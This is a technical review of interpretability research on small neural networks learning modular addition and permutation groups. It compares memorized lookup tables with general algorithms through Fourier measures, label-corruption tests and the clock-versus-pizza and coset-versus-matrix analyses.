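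The result also depends on how one measures the total size of the weights. Ordinary weight decay adds up the squares of all the weights. The theorem instead cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector and adds up the cubes. Doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubed length by eight, so splitting the same output among many neurons doesn't change the total. With squares, doubling the weights only quadruples the neuron's contribution to the total, which favors a few large neurons, and the proof no longer works. Morwani and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary weight decay and the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Its neurons typically had about 90% of their power in one frequency, close to the theorem's pattern but not an exact match.

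At p = 113, the theorem requires all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed relied on five. Margin maximization therefore helps explain why waves appear, but not how many frequencies a standard transformer uses.

The proof needs the full table because it gives all p² pairs equal weight and uses their symmetry, which a random training set lacks. It can't be used to predict a network's outputs on held-out pairs. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to sums of more than two numbers, also on the full dataset. In their experiments, however, they trained on half of the inputs and tested on the rest. With four numbers modulo 47, which gives about 4.9 million inputs, each neuron again settled on a single frequency and together the neurons covered every frequency, so the pattern does not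 depend on training on every input.

### A correct network without waves

Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that gets the whole table right without using the trigonometric algorithm. It has two neurons for each pair of numbers. For the pair (2, 4) modulo 5, both neurons have weight 1 on a first number of 2. On a second number of 4, the first neuron has weight 1 and the second has weight −1. The network squares each neuron's sum, subtracts the second square from the first, divides by four, and adds the result to the score for answer 1.

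| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Added to the score for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 first and 4 second | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 first, another number second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| another number first, 4 second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These two neurons affect the scores only when the input is (2, 4). The complete network is a lookup table with 2p² neurons, or 18,818 for p = 97. Its weights contain every frequency at equal strength, so a search for a few dominant waves would find none. The same construction works for any table, including one filled with random answers. Perfect accuracy on every input therefore does not imply that a network uses the trigonometric algorithm.

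The theorem offers a reason why training might not produce this solution. If the lookup network's weights have the same total size as those of the best network, its margin is only about a sixth as large at p = 71, and the gap grows roughly with the square root of p. But this particular lookup table would need 10,082 neurons at p = 71, and the trained network had only 500, so training could not have produced it in this experiment. A fairer comparison would use more compact ways of storing the answers.

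### How the waves form

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies how such a network, trained on all p² pairs, gets from very small initial weights to its final ones. In their theory, the loss stays flat while neurons slowly align with a useful frequency, then drops suddenly when a group of them grows large enough to affect the output. The process repeats with the next frequency.

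The order in which the network learns frequencies depends on how the researcher represents the numbers. Kunin and colleagues start from a list of p values and represent each number a by shifting the list a places. The network learns the strongest frequency in this list first and the weakest last. With p = 20 and a list made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the waves in that order. According to their formula for the loss, learning the first wave removes 76% of the initial loss, the second 19% and the third 5%.

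This pattern is evidence that the network didn't store each answer separately, which final accuracy can't show. After the first drop, the network outputs the strongest wave for every pair, shifted to the right sum. A learner that stored each answer separately would more plausibly produce faint copies of the whole three-wave pattern, or get some pairs right before others.

The usual format, in which a single 1 marks the number, contains every frequency at equal strength, so the theory predicts no order for it. For this case, He and colleagues propose that each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, all of which grow during training. The frequency with the largest initial amplitude and the best initial alignment between its input and output waves eventually dominates that neuron.

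In experiments on the full table modulo 23, the learned weights of each of the 512 neurons had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single-frequency pattern after training on every pair in a generalized version of the task.

In their grokking experiment, He and colleagues instead trained on a random 75% of the table, holding out about 132 pairs. The network adds its embeddings, so it can't distinguish (a, b) from (b, a). About 95 of the held-out pairs should have their mirror pair in training, and He and colleagues report that the network got such pairs right while it was still memorizing and failed on the others. Only the remaining 37 or so pairs test whether the network generalized, which it eventually did.

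### How much space does a lookup table need?

A network has enough room to store every answer in the table modulo 97, so a lack of space does not force it to find a rule. Each answer is one of 97 possibilities and takes log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits to store, so all 9,409 answers take about 62,100 bits.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much transformers can store by training them on random sequences, which contain no rule to learn. It estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, with averages of 3.51 at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision. These are lower bounds because training may not find the most efficient storage. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the transformer used by Power and colleagues, with about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings, could store 1.44 million bits, or 23 times the information in the whole table.

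Transformers might store fewer bits per parameter when memorizing tables than when memorizing long sequences. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, tested a task very close to an addition table with random answers. Their dataset had 96 × 96 = 9,216 cells, each containing one of 96 answers. After an extensive search for good training settings, a one-layer transformer of width 45 memorized every cell. By their formulas it has about 33,600 parameters, so it stored about 1.8 bits per parameter. Power and colleagues' transformer is about 12 times as large, and on one operation it memorized 95% of a table without generalizing.

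Limited capacity can't explain why these networks learn addition. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, models memorized until they reached capacity and only then began to generalize. By contrast, half of the division table takes about 31,000 bits to store, or 2% of the estimated capacity of the network that grokked it. Something else, such as a bias toward large margins or small weights, must lead these networks to learn the rule.

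### What separates a lookup table from an algorithm?

An algorithm can handle every input of an unbounded task, while a finite lookup table can't. Addition modulo 97 has only 9,409 inputs, so a complete lookup table and an algorithm compute the same function and can differ only in how they compute it. One could compare the length of their descriptions, how much they reuse their parts, or how their outputs change when someone modifies them.

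**Description length.** A line of code can state the rule for addition, whereas the table takes 62,100 bits. The difficulty is in applying this comparison to a network. The 400,000 parameters in Power and colleagues' transformer take up 12.8 million bits at 32 bits each, whatever they compute. The relevant length is that of the shortest description of the weights, and no general method can compute it. (Proof length, a related measure of understanding, has the advantage that one can write the proof down and count.)

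Even the shortest description of a network may not show whether it is a lookup table. A short program can generate all the weights of Morwani and colleagues' lookup network, because the answers it stores follow the rule for addition. The result also depends on what the description can assume. At p = 97, the lookup network has 56,454 nonzero weights and the smallest trigonometric network covered by the theorem has up to 111,744, so the lookup network is simpler by this count. But if the description can refer to cosine waves, the trigonometric network takes only four numbers per neuron, or 1,536 in all. It is more informative to compare how the networks grow with p, since the lookup network needs 2p² neurons and the trigonometric one needs 4(p − 1), but this requires training networks at several moduli.

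Morris and colleagues use description length to separate memorization from generalization. They define unintended memorization as the information a model holds about its particular dataset beyond what the general rule determines. This measure works for random sequences and text. For a complete addition table, however, the rule determines every answer, so the measure is zero whether a network memorized the table or learned the rule.

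**Reuse of parts.** In the lookup network, each pair of neurons handles one cell of the table. In the trigonometric network, every neuron contributes to nearly every sum. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's Fourier fraction captures some of this difference. It is the share of the variation in a network's hidden features, across the whole table, that depends only on the sum a + b. The fraction works out to 40% for the trigonometric network in Morwani and colleagues' theorem and about 0.02% for their lookup network at p = 97.

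The measure depends on where in the network one applies it. Any network that gives the right answers with full confidence scores 100% at its output, because its predictions depend only on the sum. A deeper lookup network could also score 100% in a late hidden layer if that layer represented all pairs with the same answer in the same way.

Reuse is also a matter of degree, and there is no obvious point at which a lookup table with some reuse becomes an algorithm. A table with a single entry for a + b and b + a uses most of its entries twice, but few people would call it an algorithm for addition. The trigonometric network also contains small lookup tables, since its weights store a cosine value for each number. It counts as more of an algorithm because it combines a few of these tables to produce thousands of answers.

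Interventions that delete part of a network come closest to testing how it computes, but researchers have to work out what each hypothesis predicts. Deleting two neurons from the lookup network removes one answer and leaves the other 9,408 intact, while deleting a frequency from the trigonometric network changes the scores for every pair.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other activation functions, without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, x², x⁴, x⁸, the exponential and a smoothed version of ReLU, but fell to about chance with x and x³. The researchers concluded that the network relies on the even part of the activation function, the part that treats x and −x alike.

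Morwani and colleagues' lookup network would pass the same tests, so this robustness isn't evidence against a lookup table. With ReLU in place of squaring, for instance, the right answer scores 1/2 and every other answer scores 1/4. The right answer also scores highest with the absolute value, the higher even powers, the exponential and the smoothed ReLU. With x, all the answers tie, so both networks fail. Of the functions that He and colleagues tried, only x³ distinguishes the two networks, because the lookup network still works with it and the other doesn't.

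### The case for and against full coverage

Training on the whole table removes the choice of split as a source of variation. Two runs with the same settings then differ only in their initial weights and, if the researcher uses batches, in the order of the data. No run can fail because of an unlucky or symmetric split, and there is no test score for mirror pairs to inflate. The symmetry of the full table also makes theorems like those of Morwani and colleagues possible. With a modulus as small as 23, splitting the table loses these advantages and yields only a few dozen informative test pairs.

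When a network is trained on every input, a partial rule with stored exceptions, like the predictor that Feldman and colleagues studied, can look like a complete rule. If the rule is right on 95% of the table, accuracy after training is still 100%, whereas accuracy on a held-out set would have been about 95%. A researcher could then find the exceptions only by examining the weights and activations, and could easily overlook a few neurons that store answers when most show clean waves.

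Full coverage is therefore useful for explaining why a certain structure emerges, but poorly suited to showing that the structure alone accounts for the network's answers. Researchers can do both by repeating a full-table experiment with some pairs held out and checking whether the same structure appears. He and colleagues did this in their grokking experiment, although their small modulus left few pairs for the test. At p = 97, holding out 10% of the unordered pairs would leave about 475 test pairs with no mirror pair in training.

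## How can stored answers be told apart from a general algorithm inside a network?

Held-out accuracy is hard to interpret when the training set contains mirrored versions of test pairs, and it can't be measured when the training set covers every input. Researchers can instead remove parts of a trained network's computation and see which answers stay correct. They can also train on some wrong answers, so that the memorized answer to those examples differs from the one the rule gives.

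### Removing waves from the scores

Nanda and colleagues built two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, around the trigonometric algorithm that their network uses. Both start from the scores that the network gives a candidate answer c on all p² input pairs. A Fourier transform rewrites this table of scores exactly as a sum of waves in a and b, which split into three parts:

score for c = M_c + K_c(a, b) + R_c(a, b).

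M_c is the average score over the table. K_c contains the waves at the key frequencies, the few that the trained network relies on. Each key frequency contributes four products, cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb). The coefficient of the first product is 4/p² times the sum, over all pairs, of the score multiplied by cos(wa)cos(wb), and the other coefficients are computed the same way. R_c contains the remaining terms. With five key frequencies and p = 113, K_c has 20 of the 12,769 terms.

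Restricted loss uses the scores M_c + K_c, and excluded loss uses M_c + R_c. In both cases the loss is the usual one, the average over input pairs of

−log(e^(score of the right answer) / Σ_c e^(score for c)).

A network that gives all 113 answers the same score has a loss of log 113, or about 4.7. Nanda and colleagues compute excluded loss on the training pairs, where the network can get the right answer either by storing it or by calculating it.

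Suppose a memorizer gives each stored answer a score of 20 and everything else a score of 0. Its scores form isolated spikes. Each spike contains a little of every frequency, so removing the 20 terms at the key frequencies barely changes it. If a network's scores come entirely from cosines at those frequencies, the same removal leaves nothing. The table gives the approximate losses for p = 113 with five key frequencies.

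| Imaginary network | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizer trained on 30% of pairs | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Order-blind memorizer trained on 30% of pairs | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Memorizer trained on every pair | none held out | 3.1 | 0 |
| Network that adds angles | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |

The memorizers' restricted loss is below 4.7 because keeping only these waves blends pairs with the same sum. Blank cells get a small part of the scores stored for training pairs, so the right answer scores slightly higher than the others almost everywhere. Restricted accuracy would therefore be close to 100% for the first memorizer, which has learned nothing about addition. Real networks make confident wrong guesses on unseen pairs, which would reduce this effect, but loss is a safer measure than accuracy.

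Nanda and colleagues repeated the removals on four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11. This is worse than giving every answer the same score, so the remaining waves must have favored wrong answers. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the original loss to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

### Three phases of training

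Nanda and colleagues then computed both losses throughout the training of their main network and divided the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

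During circuit formation, training loss stays flat while excluded loss rises. The network still gets its training pairs right, but it increasingly relies on the key frequencies to do so. The sum of its squared weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the remaining stored answers, which had been interfering with the network's output on unseen pairs. On this account, the sudden rise in held-out accuracy comes at the end of a gradual process.

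The rise in excluded loss is stronger evidence than the fall in restricted loss. Restricted loss could fall a little just because the stored scores grow, as the memorizer's restricted loss of 4.2 shows, but stored answers alone can't make excluded loss rise. Excluded loss did not rise in a run without weight decay, where the network never generalized.

These curves can only be computed after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also computed excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and took the largest value, which doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. The resulting curves looked broadly similar.

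### Training on wrong answers

When the labels are correct, a stored answer and a calculated answer are the same on every training pair. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made them differ by randomizing the labels of a random fraction ξ of the training pairs. Their main example used a network with 500 neurons that square their input, trained on half of the table modulo 97. With ξ = 0.35, about 1,650 of the 4,704 training pairs were corrupted.

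Three kinds of learner would then give different results:

| Learner | Clean training pairs | Corrupted pairs, scored against the label | Corrupted pairs, scored against the true sum | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizer | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Rule only | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Rule with stored exceptions | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

When all the labels are correct, a train-test split can't distinguish the last two learners, because both answer every training and held-out pair correctly. Corrupting some training labels separates them on the training data. A corrupted pair is also a harder test of the rule than a held-out pair, because the network has to give the true sum despite being trained on a wrong one.

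Without regularization, Doshi and colleagues' network learned a general rule and memorized exceptions to it. It fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and still scored close to 100% on held-out pairs.

To find where the network kept the exceptions, they used the inverse participation ratio, a measure of how concentrated a list of numbers is. They took the Fourier transform of a neuron's weights and computed

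IPR = Σ uᵢ⁴ / (Σ uᵢ²)²,

where uᵢ is the size of the i-th Fourier component. If one component has all the strength, the ratio is 1, and if m components share it equally, the ratio is 1/m. A single wave has at most a cosine part and a sine part, so it scores at least 0.5. A neuron that responds to just one number contains every frequency about equally and scores around 0.01 when p = 97. Each neuron's final value is the average over its weights for the first number, the second number and the output.

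The neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. Doshi and colleagues then deleted neurons one at a time:

- When they started from the lowest ratio, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell, while accuracy on held-out and clean training pairs stayed high.
- When they started from the highest ratio, accuracy on held-out and clean training pairs fell, while the network kept its answers to the corrupted pairs.

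The second result suggests that the network used the rule for most of the clean pairs instead of storing their answers separately, and memorized mainly the exceptions.

Strong weight decay removed the exceptions during training. The network first reached high accuracy on both the training and held-out pairs. Its training accuracy then dropped from 100% to about 100(1 − ξ)%, or 65%, because it now gave the true sums for the corrupted pairs, which didn't match their labels. Held-out accuracy stayed at 100%, and the low-ratio neurons almost disappeared. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, kept the low-ratio neurons but scaled down their outputs. With even stronger weight decay, all the weights eventually shrank toward zero and the network lost the rule too.

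### How cleanly do the two separate?

The same neurons can hold both a general rule and memorized answers. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with ReLU neurons on half of the table modulo 113, with up to 80% wrong labels. Dividing the neurons into generalizing and memorizing groups helped only somewhat. Keeping only the strongest frequency within each neuron worked much better, bringing test accuracy close to 100% even with 80% wrong labels. Liu and Lu conclude that the network had learned the rule but the memorized wrong labels masked it.

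However, the frequency filter may itself supply part of the rule. The neurons in a lookup network like the one in the previous section have no strongest frequency. If the filter picks one at random for each answer, a stored answer i + j = c becomes a set of waves that, for any input (a, b), add to the score of a + b + (c − i − j). When the stored answer is correct, c − i − j is zero, so the waves favor the right answer. The contributions from wrong stored answers are scattered across different outputs. At 80% noise, the training half still contains about 1,277 correct answers, enough to outweigh those scattered contributions, so the filtered lookup network would also score close to 100%.

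High accuracy after filtering therefore needs to be compared with the accuracy of a filtered lookup table. Another of Liu and Lu's tests avoids this problem by replacing ReLU with squaring in the trained networks. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. Squaring contains no information about which pairs share a sum, so an improvement on unseen pairs must come from something already in the weights.

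*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) also found structure in networks that had failed to generalize. With 30% wrong labels, validation accuracy fell from above 99.9% to below 1%. Yet in the most strongly periodic neurons, all three sets of weights still had the same frequency, and the phase (horizontal shift) of the output wave was still the sum of the two input phases, as addition requires. The restriction to periodic neurons matters because a lookup neuron that stores 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5 also satisfies the phase rule, since its weights peak at 2, 4 and 1.

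Doshi and colleagues' network generalized almost perfectly with slightly more noise, so how much corruption a network tolerates depends on its design and training. A network trained on corrupted labels may also store more answers than one trained on clean labels, because it has more exceptions to store. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the training labels unchanged and measuring how well outputs added to the network can predict random labels. In image classifiers, this measure reliably indicated how many wrong training labels the network had memorized.

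### A control with no rule to learn

Giving every pair a random label (ξ = 1) is a useful control because it leaves the network no rule to learn. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 networks on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, and another 16 on the same input pairs after randomly labelling the whole table. All 32 networks fitted their training data. Within 40,000 epochs, 11 of the 16 networks trained on true sums generalized. The networks trained on random labels ended at an average test accuracy of 0.90%, compared with 0.885% for guessing.

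Because the split is matched, the choice of pairs can't explain the difference. The random-label control also checks for exact repeats between the training and test sets, since overlap would have raised its test score above chance.

The labels must be random for each pair. Opus and Lu first planned to shuffle the answer symbols, so that every sum of 3 might become a 7. They dropped this plan because a network could still learn the shuffled labels by adding the numbers and then looking up the new symbol in a list of 113 entries.

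The random-label control would not reveal leaks between mirror pairs such as (2, 4) and (4, 2), because it assigned them labels independently. Giving both orders the same random label would fix this. A memorizer that ignores order and was trained on 30% of the pairs would then score about 30% on the held-out pairs, even though the labels would still contain no addition to learn.

Opus and Lu use the control only to show that a network trained on random labels doesn't generalize. They had planned to compare its weights with those of the other networks at matching epochs, to isolate the effect of continued training, but did not. Such a network could also be a baseline for the internal measures. For instance, if its excluded loss rose during training, a rise in another network's excluded loss would no longer be good evidence of a general algorithm.

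### Do these measures find only what they look for?

The main objection to restricted loss, excluded loss and the inverse participation ratio is that they all test for waves, so a network that added numbers in some other way could look like a memorizer. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, and some of their networks fit the measures less well. The networks trained with 20% dropout got about 99.6% of held-out pairs right, but their embeddings were not concentrated in a few frequencies. Cosines at the key frequencies explained only 71–74% of the variation in their scores, compared with 95% for the main network.

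The measures can also be uninformative on other tasks. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted restricted loss to a task in which the network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. In one of their runs, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 but took until about epoch 9,600 to reach 95% test accuracy, so restricted loss would have shown no progress for nearly all of that time.

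The objection affects negative results more than positive ones. If a network's loss stays near zero when only the key waves are kept, those waves are enough to produce its answers, whatever the researcher expected to find. If this restricted loss is high, the network could be using stored answers or an unfamiliar algorithm.

Some measures assume less about the algorithm. The one in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) requires the researcher to know which kind of wave suits the task, but not how the network combines the waves. It was a poor predictor of when a network would grok. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes that its Fourier measure is unsuitable for permutations of five objects, and also offers an entropy measure that needs no particular set of waves. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tracks hidden progress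 on several tasks without using their structure, but acknowledges that its measures reveal less about which algorithm the network has learned.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use a test that assumes no algorithm. They freeze the network's hidden features, fit a new output layer to the training pairs alone, and score it on held-out pairs. In 20 runs modulo 31, the new output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 training steps before the network itself did. The features therefore supported generalization well before the network's own output layer used them.

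Lin and Wang briefly raise or lower weight decay at different points in training and measure how this shifts the time of generalization, a method that doesn't involve waves. In their example run, early changes had no consistent effect. From around epoch 5,000, while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases in weight decay consistently made generalization happen earlier, and larger decreases delayed it. The results reveal a change during training that test accuracy doesn't show, but they don't identify what the network has learned.

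Label corruption is the most useful answer to the objection because accuracy on corrupted pairs, unlike the inverse participation ratio, doesn't depend on finding waves. If a network gives the true sum for a pair whose label was wrong, it has learned something beyond that label, whatever method it uses.

### Which tests survive leaks and complete coverage?

| Test | When mirror pairs leak | When training covers every pair |
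|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Work | Work if the network uses only a few frequencies |
| True sums on corrupted pairs | Work if both orders get the same wrong label | Work |
| Inverse participation ratio with pruning | Works, with the same precaution for the labels | Works, using corrupted pairs in place of held-out ones |
| Random labels | Reveal the leak only if both orders share a label | Show only that the network can store the table |
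| New output layer fitted to training pairs | Fails unless the score leaves out leaked pairs | Fails, because there is nothing to score it on |

The precaution for corrupted labels matters because a network could otherwise copy the true sum from a clean mirror pair. It matters even more for networks that add their embeddings, which, as Liu and Lu point out, can't fit different labels for the two orders of a pair. With half of the table in training and ξ = 0.35, such a network could reach at most about 86% training accuracy, however much it memorized. A researcher might mistake the shortfall for evidence that the network had learned the rule instead of fitting the wrong labels.

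When the training set covers every possible input, mislabeled pairs can take the place of a held-out set. For addition modulo 97, a researcher could train on all 9,409 pairs but give 10% of them (about 940) wrong labels, using the same wrong label for (a, b) and (b, a). If the network then gave the true sum for most of the mislabeled pairs, it could not have copied those answers from the training labels for either order.

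Excluded loss is less reliable in this setting because some networks use every frequency, as those trained on the full table modulo 23 did. Modulo 113, equally weighted cosines at all 56 frequencies add up to a single spike at the right answer. A complete lookup table produces the same spike, so no test of the output scores can distinguish the two networks. The inverse participation ratio can still distinguish them because it is computed from individual neurons, which each hold a single wave in the network that adds cosines but a mixture of waves in the lookup table.

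## Does a correct answer on every input prove an explanation of the algorithm?

A researcher can run a network trained on addition modulo 59 on all 3,481 input pairs in a moment. This exhaustive evaluation gives the network's exact accuracy, but it doesn't show how the network gets its answers. A network that scores 100% could be a lookup table, like the one Morwani and colleagues constructed. Even a network that has learned a general rule could carry it out in several ways. In one case, researchers found two different algorithms behind equally accurate addition networks. In another, two groups studied the same kind of network on the same task and proposed different algorithms.

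### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used ordinary attention, which weights each input symbol by an amount that depends on the input, and others used fixed attention, which always weights both numbers equally. The two networks they analyzed most closely, one of each kind, both placed the numbers around circles but used the circles differently.

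The network with ordinary attention added the two angles, as in the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which ordinary attention makes possible.

The network with fixed attention used what they call the pizza algorithm, which works inside the circle:

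1. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center.
2. It doubles the midpoint's angle. The two ends of a line are 180 degrees apart, so doubling gives the same angle for both.
3. It scores each candidate answer by how close the candidate's angle is to the doubled angle, and multiplies the scores by the midpoint's distance from the center.

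The table shows three pairs that sum to 1 modulo 5, where the angle of 1 is 72°.

| Pair | Midpoint's angle | Doubled angle | Midpoint's distance from center | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 216° | 72° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 36° | 72° | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| (2, 4) | 216° | 72° | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |

In general, the clock gives candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and the pizza gives it

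|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pizza can double an angle t without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. It is weak on pairs that lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoints are close to the center. Modulo 59, the extra factor falls to about 0.027 for the worst pairs, so a little noise could change the answer. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

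### Telling the two apart

With an odd modulus, both formulas give the right answer the highest score on every pair, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues measured how the scores vary. To compute "distance irrelevance", they took the standard deviation of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as it does in the pizza. "Gradient symmetry" measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings. These responses should match in the pizza, because it adds the embeddings first, but they generally don't in the clock.

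| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

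Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. But the architecture doesn't fully determine the algorithm. After several tries, a very wide transformer with fully ordinary attention also learned the pizza algorithm.

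### What discarding runs does to the claim

Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 input pairs, about 2,785, and used the other 696 for validation. After 20,000 epochs, they discarded every run with less than 100% validation accuracy. Because most pairs were in training, a model that memorized the training pairs and ignored the order of the inputs would get about 79% of the validation pairs right. The remaining 149 or so have no mirror pair (the same two inputs in reverse order) in training, and a run that passed the filter got those right too. If it also fit all its training pairs, it was correct on every possible input.

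One network of each kind is enough to show that perfect accuracy is compatible with more than one algorithm, so discarding the other runs doesn't weaken this claim. The filter ensures that the networks are equally accurate.

The filter matters more for claims about how often each algorithm appears. A single validation error removes a run, and the pizza algorithm handles opposite pairs poorly, which may make such errors more likely. Suppose 100 runs learn each algorithm, and 40 pizza runs and 10 clock runs fall short of 100% validation accuracy. Pizza runs would then make up 40% of the remaining runs, although they were half of all runs. Zhong and colleagues report only that most runs passed. The switch they describe is therefore a finding about successful runs, and its exact location could change if the failed runs were included.

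A second filter removed many more networks from the main comparison by keeping only those with nearly perfect circles in their embeddings. Just 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work. Some may have used imperfect versions of the clock or pizza algorithm, since the filter was strict. Even so, neither algorithm was an established explanation for most of the accurate networks.

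### Two readings of the permutation networks

The second case concerns S₅, the group of permutations of five objects that Power and colleagues used, and S₆, the group of all 720 permutations of six objects. Given two permutations, a and b, the network has to output ab, the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks do this by multiplying matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then compares the result with each candidate c, using as the score the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for ab combined with the inverse of c.

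The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because combining ab with its inverse leaves every object in place. With 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place, which is five for the right answer and at most three for any other.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence from their main S₅ network:

- Traces from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores.
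- The same two representations accounted for nearly all the variation in the embeddings.
- The matrices for ab could be recovered almost exactly from the hidden neurons.
- Removing the main representation's matrix for ab from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal scores.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical neuron received only a few distinct values from each input, and that sets of permutations shared a value. These sets were cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, the permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset.

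In one of their examples, each of the two permutations contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron, and the contributions sum to zero if and only if the combined permutation sends 1 to 5. If the neuron fires, the answer can't be a permutation that sends 1 to 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. Enough neurons of this kind rule out every answer but one, without multiplying any matrices.

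Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and more than 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. They also argued that their account explains the match with the traces, because the number of cosets that ab and c share correlates with the trace. But they found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the trivial one-dimensional case that records whether a permutation is even or odd.

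### Interventions that fit more than one explanation

Stander and colleagues also altered their trained networks, and accuracy changed as the coset account predicted. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that this was weak evidence, by repeating the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. These networks can't use the coset algorithm because 53 is prime, so the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

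| Intervention | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects went in the same direction every time. Stander and colleagues had found it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account didn't predict. But the same replacement also lowered the loss for arithmetic modulo 53. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. In the networks they understand, the x/2 terms cancel out across neurons, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the useful signal.

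A lookup table would also pass some of these tests. If Morwani and colleagues' lookup network used ReLU instead of squaring, reversing one sign would reduce its accuracy to 0%, and reversing both would leave it at 100%. An intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that other plausible explanations predict a different result.

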